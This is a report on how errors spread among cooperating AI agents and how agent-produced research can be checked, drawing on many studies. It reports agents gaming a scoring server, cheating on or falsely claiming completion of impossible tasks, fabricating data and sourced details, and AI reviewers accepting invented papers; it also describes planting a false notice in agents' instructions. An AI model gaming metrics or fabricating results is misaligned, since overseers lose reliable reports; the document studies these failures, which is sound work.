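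Their condition for the claim's early growth, which resembles one from epidemiology, is that β × ρ is greater than δ. β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim after reading it in a colleague's message, and δ is the chance per round that an agent drops it. The spectral radius, ρ, measures how strongly the reading links between agents feed back on one another. It is 4 for five agents who all read one another and 2 for a lead with four workers. In a test where all five read one another, the researchers estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, so β × ρ was 1.48, far above δ. However, the claim in this test was a meaningless codeword, which agents have little reason to correct.

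The condition also misses a simple case, the one-way chain. There, ρ is zero, so the condition predicts no growth. But an error can still pass from the first agent to the last, as it did at the dishwasher maker, because it has to survive each handoff only once.

The main experiment used six common software frameworks for running teams of three or four agents. The researchers gave one agent a plausible but outdated notice saying that a data source had moved. Although the teams included reviewers, every agent eventually adopted the error in five of the frameworks, and an average of 89% did in the sixth.

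These figures are probably too high for ordinary mistakes, because the researchers put the notice into the agent's standing instructions, which agents normally have good reason to follow. When they inserted other false claims into the same frameworks as plain messages, the claims rarely reached the final product, with one exception at 47%. The experiment shows that a reviewer may not stop an error that looks official, but it did not measure a rate for errors in general.

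How far an error spread depended heavily on which agent got it first. In the two frameworks where a lead agent coordinates the others, an error planted with the lead reached every agent. An error planted with a worker reached only 10% of agents in one framework and 16% in the other, because the lead seldom passed it on. In the dishwasher case, the researcher was a worker, but it wrote its mistake into a document that all the agents used. To protect the most influential points in a team, a firm should therefore check the lead's instructions and the shared documents first.

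The researchers also tried correcting the error at different times. On average, the agents had produced 1.0 rounds' worth of contaminated work before a correction at step 2, and 3.9 before a correction at step 6. Later corrections therefore left more work to clean up. The researchers describe this as a growing resistance to correction, but the measure only counts work done before the correction arrived, so it does not show that agents became less willing to accept one.

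In *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively*, Xu, An and colleagues (2026) studied whether agents keep a false belief once the group is gone. They called this the Mandela effect, after the many people who wrongly remembered that Nelson Mandela had died in prison in the 1980s. They asked 13 models 4,838 multiple-choice questions, first with each model alone and then after a conversation in which other agents argued for a wrong answer. In the most persuasive version, one agent proposed the answer, others added invented details, agreement and an expert's endorsement, and a doubter came to agree.

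Every model did worse after this conversation. The error rate rose from 17.6% to 41.6% for GPT-5 and from 25.5% to 74.8% for Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model. The other agents always pushed a false answer, so the study measures how easily a group can mislead an agent, not how often cooperating agents would form such a group.

The researchers then had the model summarize the conversation, much as Village agents condense their memories, and answer again later using only the summary. After talking to a group without special roles, GPT-5 got wrong 27% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, but only 3% when it relied on the summary. For Claude 3.5 Haiku the rate fell only slightly, from 53% to 49%, and for the small Llama 3.1 8B it rose from 62% to 85%. Figures for the group with special roles are less reliable. GPT-5's reported error rate with the summary is 39%, but the questions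 it originally got wrong and those it changed from right to wrong add up to at most 19%.

Groups without special roles became more persuasive as they grew, up to about seven agents. Groups with special roles were most persuasive with six members and backfired with nine or more. Xu and colleagues suggest that such a large, well-coordinated group made the model suspicious. They didn't test that explanation directly, and a real team of agents would rarely look so staged.

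### Whether better models will solve the problem

GPT-5 recovered much better than the older and smaller models. This supports a common reply to all this evidence, that better models will make fewer mistakes and handle other agents' mistakes more sensibly. In August 2026, Anthropic tested several generations of Claude models and found progress on two different skills.

In the test with the lying scout, the listening agent made ten to fifteen decisions per run, and nobody told it that a source might be unreliable. As the scout lied more often, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 0.62, while the accuracy of Mythos 5, the strongest model in the comparison, stayed near 0.85.

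The other test was a hidden profile task like the hiring panel. Four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy, and Anthropic divided the facts so that the shared ones favored the worse option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 runs. Groups of the other models did so in only 17% to 36%. If each agent had tossed a coin, at least three of the four would have picked the better option 31% of the time, so for most models discussion did little or nothing to improve the choice. The task itself was easy, since a single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time.

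Better models should therefore reduce the problem, and the jump to Mythos 5 is too large to dismiss, but larger models don't always do better. Xu and colleagues also measured the share of a model's correct answers that at least one of their groups could overturn. Among the Claude 3.5 models, it fell from 72.0% for the smaller Haiku to 39.6% for Sonnet, but among the Qwen3 models it rose slightly with size, from 89.3% to 92.2%.

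Firms may also lose the gains from better agents by giving them longer jobs. Without checks, cutting the error rate per step from 2% to 0.5% raises the share of error-free 50-step jobs from 36% to 78%. If the firm then assigns 200-step jobs, the share falls back to 37%.

An agent that trusts its colleagues too readily will repeat their mistakes, while an agent that distrusts them will ignore the one colleague who has noticed something important. Anthropic concludes that simply making agents more or less trusting would fix one fault and worsen the other.

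Training an agent to resist a group's false claims can teach it to reject whatever the group says. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of resisting false claims from a group, and the share of its correct answers that a role-playing group could overturn fell from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the other agents gave the correct answer, the trained model abandoned its own correct answer 38.5% of the time. After the researchers added examples in which the group was right, the model abandoned 21.5% of its correct answers when the group was wrong and only 1.1% when the group was right.

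So the trade-off is avoidable. Balanced training removed most of it in that experiment, and Mythos 5 did well on both of Anthropic's tests. It helps if an agent can tell a good objection from a bad one, but it often can't do this from the messages alone. Suppose a reviewer gets a hundred objections, each from a single agent disputing a different figure that the others accept, and thirty are right. If the reviewer accepts them all, it corrects thirty figures and introduces seventy errors. If it rejects them all, thirty wrong figures remain. To do better, it has to check the disputed figures against their sources.

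Even with Mythos 5, dividing the facts among four agents reduced accuracy. The groups gave the right answer about 85% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. If all the facts behind a decision fit into one agent's context window, putting them there is safer than relying on a discussion to bring them together. A firm may still have good reasons to divide work, such as speed or having more material than one agent can read.

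## Sorting work by how well its results can be checked

When a group of agents shares an error, the harm depends on how their work is checked. If they are writing a proof that a computer will check, a false belief wastes their time, because no proof that relies on it will pass. If they are advising a firm on whether to enter a new market, the belief can reach the recommendation unchecked.

Suppose a team of agents agrees on a wrong result in 100 of every 1,000 jobs. A test that catches 99% of wrong results would miss one of them, while a reviewer that catches 40% would miss sixty. The agents reinforce one another's errors equally often in both cases, so the sixtyfold difference comes from the checking.

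### Three questions about a task

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks by two questions. The first is whether a task has clear criteria for success, as a mathematical proof does. If it doesn't, the second is whether people can still judge the result. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though the rule is hard to write down. The paper counts a task as hard to supervise only if the answer to both questions is no.

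Many creative tasks lack clear criteria but are still easy to judge. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents each build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. The newer models got most of their code changes accepted into the shared project, but the games were too fast for people to play and had baffling interfaces. Anyone who tried one would have noticed these problems within minutes.

A manager sorting tasks can start by asking whether each one has a test that the agents cannot alter. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* lists five properties that make a test useful for training AI: people agree on what a good solution is, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it.

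If that is right, agents will look most impressive on work with the best tests, and their record there may mislead managers about how well they do other work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026, AI would succeed half the time on some easily checked programming tasks that would take a person years. *benchmarking real work* warns that standard tests include too few tasks that are hard to evaluate, so they may overstate what agents can do in long projects. A test can also check less than the job requires. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, the research organization METR found that many code changes that passed a benchmark's tests were not good enough for the project to accept.

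The manager should also ask how soon anyone will find out whether the work was right, and how much checking it will cost. A reader's comment on *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* separates tasks that are expensive to check from those that are hard to check for other reasons. A firm can pay an expert to spend two weeks checking a report, but more money won't help if no expert can tell a good report from a bad one.

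Finally, work differs in how much harm an undetected error would do and whether the firm could recover from it. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a bad drug may kill them. Testing it in a petri dish is safe, but the result may not carry over to people.

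### A proof and a search for software flaws

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question was whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. The proof shows that it doesn't always, because under a smooth outside force the fluid's speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

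According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. OpenAI asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to show that they can break down. It later used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group to guide further work. The proof came about 88 hours after the first agents started. By then, the agents had sent 2.7 million messages about the problem.

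A false intermediate result could have spread to thousands of agents this way. But OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean and verifying it. Lean is a language that lets a computer check every step, so the outcome does not depend on how many agents believe a step. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that the Lean version is public and anyone can rerun the check, so no one has to trust OpenAI.

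Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* explains that people still have to verify one thing, which is that the statement proved in Lean is equivalent to the original problem. If the agents had translated the problem wrongly, Lean would have accepted a correct proof of something else. But comparing two statements is far less work than following the whole proof.

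The check also cannot show who deserves credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had solved related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge using several companies' models, appeared to suggest that OpenAI might have benefited from their unpublished work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work, but it cannot rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

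Anthropic's search for flaws in 15 open-source software projects had a less certain check, in which 45 agents reviewed one another's findings and another agent acted as arbiter. The agents, running on Claude Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws while generating 27 million tokens (pieces of text). Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 flaws with 6.5 million tokens. About half of the group's flaws were outside the core code that Anthropic had told the separate agents to search. Within the core code, both methods needed about the same number of tokens per flaw.

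The count of 266 depends on the arbiter, which could make the same mistakes as the other agents. But a programmer can often test a reported flaw by trying to trigger it. One agent's mistake also did limited damage, because the agents did not build on one another's findings.

A claim that no flaws remain is much harder to test. The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found, or 57%. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches, and the same method gives a rough estimate of the flaws that remain. If the group also found about 57% of all flaws in the core code, the 133 or so it found there suggest a total of around 230, with about 90 missed by both searches. The real number is probably higher, because agents running on the same model tend to miss the same flaws. A firm could therefore rely on agents to find flaws, but not to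 declare its software safe.

### Research with a score

Some research has a score that stands in for the real goal. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an example from alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. The problem was how a weak model can train a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, which is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it does as well as it would after training on correct answers.

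Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97. The agents' work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents developed their methods on data about which chat replies people prefer, and the methods worked less well on other tasks. In Anthropic's tests, the best method scored 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on math but made the model worse on code.

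Anthropic also tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with its production training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's announcement calls this the agents' most effective method, but *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the technical account by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The failure therefore doesn't show that the 0.97 method would also have failed. Wen and colleagues suspect that their setup was at fault, but also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they were developed on.

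The agents also gamed the metric by raising their scores without doing what the scores were meant to measure. They sent their predictions to a separate server that returned only a score, so they could not see the correct answers or alter the test. But the server allowed unlimited attempts, so the agents took the five questions they were least sure about, changed one answer at a time, and resubmitted to see whether the score rose. On math problems, one agent skipped the weak teacher after noticing that the most common answer was usually right. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked, although they were supposed to train a model to judge it.

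Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the setup, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely strict, at around ten for hundreds of hours of work. A second set of test questions, chosen to differ from the first, did not expose the shortcuts in math and code because the same shortcuts worked there. Researchers therefore need to keep agents from learning a test's answers as well as from tampering with it, and the final test should use data the agents have never worked with.

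In August 2026, Anthropic applied some of these lessons in a larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner). Teams of five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to reduce ten faults, including deception and sycophancy (going along with what a user believes even when it is false). For each fault, the agents tried to raise scores on three to five public tests. The researchers kept another test hidden from the agents, and a monitoring agent read the code for every method before it ran.

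The best-scoring method for each of the ten faults also improved the result on the hidden test. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. This is much stronger evidence than the April study offered that agents can find methods that work beyond the tests they are optimizing for. A later review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), but none of the reported methods involved it. In most of these cases, an agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance.

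Sharing results seems to have helped. When the researchers removed the forum where agents could read one another's findings, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, although this was a single run. The agents could also have spread bad ideas through the forum, but a separate program soon scored every method they tried.

The agents' ideas were also similar. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used another standard technique. The agents had reason to use techniques that worked, but if a popular technique has a side effect that no test measures, nearly all the methods will have that side effect.

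The study's checks were probably too weak to catch one side effect. The researchers disqualified any method that clearly harmed a model's general abilities. All ten winning methods passed, although each lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. The check was too imprecise to disqualify a method for a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points. If a rise and a fall were equally likely, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand times. The ten results are not fully independent, because some of the experiments used the same starting model, but the pattern still suggests a real loss.

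The comparison with people is weaker evidence. The agents outscored 28 researchers who each had up to eight hours to propose methods, but the researchers could not test and improve their ideas. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods are scored with a typical random error of two points, the highest score will be about five points too high.

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a more capable model. According to Anthropic, it tried more than 50 solutions in 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72% of that gap. However, the score came from an automated audit, and Sonnet 5 had been trying to raise that same score, so the result is less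 convincing than one from a hidden test. The researchers did not check whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

### When safety research has no reliable test

Bowkis and colleagues worry about the part of alignment research that has no such score. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents does the research needed to show that the next generation is safe. This research produces a safety assessment, which estimates how likely it is that the new system is not pursuing a hidden goal. They argue that the assessment could be badly wrong even if the agents doing the research have no such goal themselves.

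The argument starts from the fact that researchers can't directly test whether a powerful AI would cause a catastrophe without putting it in a position to cause one. They have to use proxies instead, such as tests of honesty, experiments on weaker models, or measurements of what happens inside a model. They then have to judge how much they can infer about the real danger from a good result on a proxy, and experts disagree about this.

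The next premise is that agents will tend to make the errors that reviewers miss. Developers train agents partly on human approval, so training discourages the errors that reviewers notice and may reward the ones they don't.

Suppose a hundred papers contain 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. They catch 74 errors and miss 26. Training then removes nine tenths of the obvious errors but none of the subtle ones. Reviewers now catch about 9 errors and miss about 19. The papers have improved, but a manager who still believes that review catches 74% of errors would estimate from the 9 caught that only about 3 remain.

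Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons why agents' errors may be harder to spot than people's. Agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under test that it is being evaluated. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers may have to rush, and future agents may use arguments that people can't follow.

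These claims are plausible, but the paper supports them mostly with arguments rather than measurements. It does cite evidence that current models misbehave on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of cases. But Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

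Another premise is that alignment researchers cannot safely learn from their most important mistakes. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether. An experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of relativity in 1905 eventually led them to give up the idea, and the delay harmed nobody. But if researchers wrongly conclude that a powerful AI is safe, a developer may release it before anyone finds the mistake.

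### Ten papers with one assumption

The remaining premise is about how to combine evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers written by agents, each giving some evidence that a new system is safe. Even if the uncertainty stated in each paper is correct, a reader can badly misjudge the system's safety by treating the ten results as independent.

Suppose that before reading them, an assessor thinks the system is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each paper's result is three times as likely if the system is safe as if it is dangerous, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 3. If the papers are independent, the assessor can multiply the ratios, and the odds in favor of safety become

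3^10 = 59,049 to 1

The chance of danger is then 1 in 59,050, or about 0.002%. But if all ten papers rest on one shared assumption, such as a particular theory of why AI assistants behave in human-like ways, together they may provide no more evidence than one paper. The odds would then be 3 to 1 against danger, a 25% chance of danger.

In an intermediate case, the assessor could still see a 10% chance, after reading the papers, that the assumption is false. If it is false, the papers provide no evidence about safety, and the chance of danger remains 50%. The overall chance of danger is therefore about 5%, nearly 3,000 times the figure calculated by treating the papers as independent. Ten more papers with the same assumption would barely change this. A study that reduced the doubt about the assumption from 10% to 1% would cut the chance of danger to about 0.5%.

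A shared assumption can be hard to find by comparing papers two at a time. If you toss two fair coins and record each result and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts tells you nothing about either of the others, but knowing any two tells you the third. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can likewise depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. The effective number of agents is calculated from the average correlation between pairs, so it would miss this dependence.

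An assessor could trust agents' papers less. With a likelihood ratio of 1.2 for each paper, ten independent papers would lower the chance of danger from 50% to only about 14%. This is safer than overconfidence, but a large research program would have achieved little. The assessor might instead ask an agent to pick the few most important papers, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time. They see two possible ways to achieve this. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill carries over, though it is hard to know whether it has. Or they could break a hard task into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two agents debate it. Someone still has to put the parts back together, which raises the problem of the ten papers again.

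### The optimists' case

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) argues for automating the research in stages. He distinguishes work that aims to raise a number, ordinary science, and conceptual research, for which people have no better method than thinking and arguing. Much alignment research resembles ordinary science, where people have a good record of telling good work from bad. Agents could do this part first and then help develop better ways to evaluate the rest.

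Researchers could hide a recent physics result from an agent and ask people outside the field to work it out with the agent's help. If they get it right, that is some evidence that the same method would help people judge work beyond their expertise. Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, and that an error in it could do much more harm than a failed experiment elsewhere.

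Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who took part in its April study, is more optimistic about how much can be measured. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, 2025) argues that several areas of alignment research already have usable scores. It also argues that researchers need to build an agent that is as good at alignment research as they are and whose work they can still read and understand, rather than align a superintelligence directly. Leike considers research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth trying, a small part of the job. Anthropic adds that agents might make up for poor taste by trying many more ideas.

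The results support much of this. Agents cheaply found methods that worked on tests they had never seen. In the August study, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human researcher's idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents did not seem to need human taste to choose a direction for this kind of problem. Wen and colleagues could understand the agents' ideas, and checking them took far less time than coming up with them would have.

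But in both studies, people had already done much of the difficult work. They chose the faults, decided which tests represented them, and inspected the test questions by hand. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that some dangerous faults may be too new or too rare to have a test. The agents also produced far too many methods for people to rerun them all, even if people could understand every one. Other agents did much of the checking.

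A reader who replied to Leike argues that even a task with a clear test contains many small judgments, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention. If agents share the same poor judgment, errors will appear throughout the work, and checking every choice would be impractical. The agents' shared preference for one sycophancy technique shows how similar their choices can be, though it doesn't show that those choices were wrong.

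The two studies therefore support Carlsmith's first stage, but they don't yet show that agents can help people evaluate conceptual research. Leike reports that Anthropic worked on hard tasks without clear criteria for much of 2025 and made little progress. The studies also don't confirm the central warning of Bowkis and colleagues, because the agents in them did not have to weigh a large body of evidence and decide whether a system is safe. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that researchers could test this by giving agents the notes and data from a finished project whose outcome the agents have not seen, then comparing their conclusions with what researchers later found.

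For now, a laboratory has good reason to let agents search for methods and run experiments. People should still choose the tests and make the final judgment about safety. People make systematic errors too, but if they work from the evidence rather than the agents' summaries, they are less likely to repeat the errors that the agents share.

### Bookkeeping, hiring and strategy

The three questions that help in judging whether a superintelligence is safe also help with office work. The answers often differ between parts of the same job.

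| Task | Test the agents cannot alter | When errors come to light | Cost of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching payments to bank records | The bank's own statement | Within a month | Usually small and reversible |
| Deciding how to classify an expense | Accounting rules, which leave room for judgment | At an audit, if at all | Wrong profits or taxes |
| Choosing whom to hire | None at the time of the decision | After months, and only for those hired | A bad hire or an unfair rejection |
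| Choosing a strategy | None at the time of the decision | After months or years | Potentially very large |

Bookkeeping is mostly checkable. If agents record a payment of €8,000 as €800, the total will not match the bank statement. But if they record an €8,000 machine as a repair, the accounts still balance, although the firm's profit for the year is wrong. Agents that all follow the same mistaken rule may repeat this error hundreds of times without failing a test. An accountant should therefore let the software check the totals and review a sample of the classifications.

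An agent that must balance the accounts might also put an unexplained difference into a miscellaneous account. This would be metric gaming, much like the tricks in Anthropic's April study. Requiring a person to approve any entry in that account would make the trick harder to hide.

In hiring, agents can check whether an applicant has a required license, because the issuing body keeps a record. Predictions of who will do the job well are much harder to check, because the firm learns how the people it hires perform but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. If several agents undervalue the same kind of applicant, the firm may never see evidence of the mistake.

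A firm also usually hires too few people to tell whether agents improve its choices. Suppose that 60% of its hires work out now and that agents would raise this to 70%. To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, the firm would need about 350 hires chosen with agents and 350 chosen without them. At twenty hires a year, that would take around 35 years. The firm can reasonably use agents to collect facts about applicants and schedule interviews, but the agents' agreement on a candidate is weak evidence that the candidate is right for the job.

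Strategy is hard to supervise for similar reasons. Carlsmith notes that profits eventually show whether a business strategy worked, but this feedback is slow and scarce. A firm rarely learns what would have happened if it had chosen differently. Still, it can often try a plan on a small scale first, which the developers of a dangerous AI might not be able to do. Griffin similarly notes that training an AI to make money could start with a virtual trading account before moving to a real one.

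Suppose the dishwasher maker signs up 35 restaurants for a three-month trial. The agents expect each restaurant to spend €6,000 a year on repairs, so the trial should bring in €52,500. But restaurants spend only €1,200 a year on average, so it brings in about €10,500. If the costs shrink in proportion to the number of customers, the trial costs about €25,000. The firm would lose about €14,500 instead of more than €1 million a year, and it would find out that the market figure was wrong even if nobody had checked the trade association's table.

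Some strategic decisions, such as merging with a competitor, can't be tried for a few months and then undone. For these decisions, the manager can still have agents look for problems in the plan, but shouldn't count their agreement as evidence that it will work.

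## Checking research that agents wrote when the reviewers are agents too

When no test can settle whether a piece of research is right, someone has to read it and judge. Agents can write ten papers in a day, far more than people can review carefully, so people may want agents to do the reviewing too. If the reviewers tend to make the same mistakes as the writers, they will approve false results, and other agents will then build on those results as reviewed science.

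### From an idea to a reviewed paper

In early 2026 the company Analemma ran an automated research system, FARS, in public. In 417 hours its agents wrote 166 papers about AI, at about $1,120 each, with no human help during the work. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes four stages that share one workspace. In the first, agents read the literature, propose a hypothesis and criticize one another's proposals. In the second, a planning agent turns the chosen proposal into an ordered list of experiments. In the third, one agent writes and runs the code after another agent has reviewed its plan. In the fourth, an analysis agent decides which claims the results support, and a writing agent drafts the paper.

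A flaw can get through at each stage. If the proposals keep failing review, FARS eventually takes the best draft it has and moves on. In the experiments, code can run without crashing and still compute the wrong thing. In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a script that split a data set into segments but divided each segment's total squared error by the number of points in the whole set. If a segment holds 20 of 100 points, this makes its average squared error five times too small. The script finished normally and produced every expected file, so a check for crashes or missing files would have missed the mistake.

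The agent that writes the paper depends on what the other agents pass on. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 made an average of 9.8 false or invented statements per paper when they worked from a short overview of the research, and 2.3 when they had a longer one. In *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), Kong, Sun and colleagues surveyed the whole research process and concluded that AI systems produce plausible results faster than they can verify them.

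Review is the last step, and in some experiments agents do that too. For example, in *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, three coding agents score every paper. Reviewers who see only the manuscript are in the same position as the dishwasher maker's reviewer, which compared documents that all relied on the same line.

### Papers with no research behind them

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested how much fabricated research AI reviewers would accept. GPT-5 wrote papers on 25 topics in AI without running any experiments, inventing the data and drawing figures from it. For each topic, it wrote four papers using each of five methods of making papers persuasive, and four more using all five together.

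Three models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) then scored each paper, and the researchers averaged the scores. To set an acceptance threshold, they had the same models score 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference that accepted 31.73% of submissions. A threshold of 7 came closest to that rate. They also used a looser threshold of 6.667, above which a paper had at least a 50% chance of having been accepted by the real conference.

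| How the agent made the paper persuasive | Accepted at 7 | Accepted at 6.667 | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectacular gains over the best earlier method | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Comparisons chosen to favor the new method | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Precise statistics and promises of code to come | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished writing and layout | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
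| A proof with a hidden gap | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All five together | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the stricter threshold, the invented papers did about as well as real submissions at worst and twice as well at best.

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives two different figures for the highest rate at which AI reviewers accepted invented papers. It is 82% in the October 2025 preprint but 18% in the abstract of the version published at the July 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The two abstracts are otherwise nearly the same, and the published one doesn't explain the change. The preprint's results don't explain it either, since the lowest acceptance rate there is 32%. The two numbers add up to 100, so one of them may be a rejection rate reported by mistake, but that is a guess. The difference matters because at 18% the invented papers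 would have done worse than real ones. Until the researchers explain it, a laboratory shouldn't quote either number as the rate at which AI reviewers accept invented research.

Both versions report that reviewers often raised an integrity concern and still gave an accepting score. In the preprint, o3 raised most of the concerns, yet it gave accepting scores to between 26% and 52% of the papers it flagged, depending on the version of the paper. For o4-mini, the figure reaches 100% in three of the six versions, but each of those three figures is based on about five flagged papers or fewer.

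Rejecting every paper that a reviewer flags would help, but not enough. Among the papers with spectacular gains, reviewers accepted 67% and flagged about 40%. Even if every flagged paper was among the accepted ones, rejecting the flagged papers would only lower the acceptance rate to about 27%.

Jiang and colleagues also told the reviewers to look for fabricated content in a mix of 50 real and 50 invented papers. The share of papers with at least one concern rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate at the stricter threshold also rose, from 28% to 44%. Some of the additional papers accepted may have been real. When the models had to label each paper, o3 identified 82% of the invented papers but also labeled 45% of the real ones as invented. The other two models identified none of the invented papers.

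The test has limits. Its reviewers were 2025 models that read each paper once and could not see code or data. The writing agent was also instructed to deceive them, unlike most research agents, but an agent can produce a polished paper with false numbers without intending to deceive anyone.

### False results without a plan to deceive

In 2025, Beel and colleagues tested The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. Five of the twelve experiments that the system proposed failed because of coding errors. It completed seven papers, four of which contained wrong or invented numbers. It also presented established techniques as new.

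Seven papers from one early system are weak evidence about current ones. *FabScore* (Zhao, Ng and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to measure the problem on a larger scale. It counts a claim as fabricated if the code doesn't do what the paper describes, or if running it gives different results, whatever the reason. Yang, Shi and colleagues report that 21.2% of the claims in that study were fabricated in this sense, and that AI reviewers missed 86.2% of them. Of the fabricated results, 85.9% contradicted logs that already existed but weren't in the manuscript.

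Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for four flaws that a reader of the finished paper would struggle to notice:

- choosing easy tests;
- letting information from the test data leak into training;
- choosing a measure of success that flatters the result;
- running many experiments and reporting the one that happened to do best on the test data.

They tested Agent Laboratory and a later version of The AI Scientist on a puzzle about sequences of colored shapes, which they had invented so that the systems could not have seen it in training. To test for the first flaw, they listed 20 data sets under meaningless names, showed the best earlier score on each, and asked the system to pick four. The systems tended to choose the data sets with high earlier scores, which were the easier ones, or the first few on the list.

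Neither system looked at the test data during training, and neither seemed to choose flattering measures on purpose. But both sometimes replaced the data they were given with data they had made up, or used only part of it, without saying so in the paper. Both also had the fourth flaw, using test results to decide which experiments to report, which favored lucky ones. Someone reading a paper that reports one experiment can't tell how many others the system ran.

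Luo and colleagues then asked a language model to decide whether a piece of research contained one of these flaws. In the 2025 version of their study, the model was right 51% of the time when it read only the paper, no better than chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 version in which the model was right 53.7% and 81.5% of the time in the same two conditions.

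Records are less useful if an agent invents them. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, Yang, Liu and Xu (2026) gave seven models 33 research tasks that no one could complete honestly, so the right response was to stop and explain why. One task came with a file of machine measurements that had nine column headings and no data. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported loading 2,400 rows. It then gave average temperatures and vibration levels, named four machines and drew up a maintenance schedule.

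Of the 231 runs, 36 (15.6%) involved misconduct, and 34.2% involved either misconduct or poor methods. Claude committed misconduct in one task and Kimi 2.5 Pro in twelve. In one of those twelve, Kimi had to write a laboratory procedure from incomplete notes. It filled in details such as a centrifuge speed and attributed them to a comparison with the literature. The speed would look like a sourced fact to any agent that used the procedure later.

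These rates don't apply to ordinary research, where most tasks are possible. The models are also from early 2026, and newer agents may do better. When Yang, Shi and colleagues ran 21 of the tasks for their own study, published in November, agents completed 18 and committed no misconduct in any of them.

When Yang, Liu and Xu removed the wording in the instructions that pressed agents to finish the task, undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%. The agents invented data as often as before, but they nearly always disclosed it. A laboratory can get much of this benefit simply by telling its agents that "I could not do this" is an acceptable result.

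### What a second AI reviewer adds

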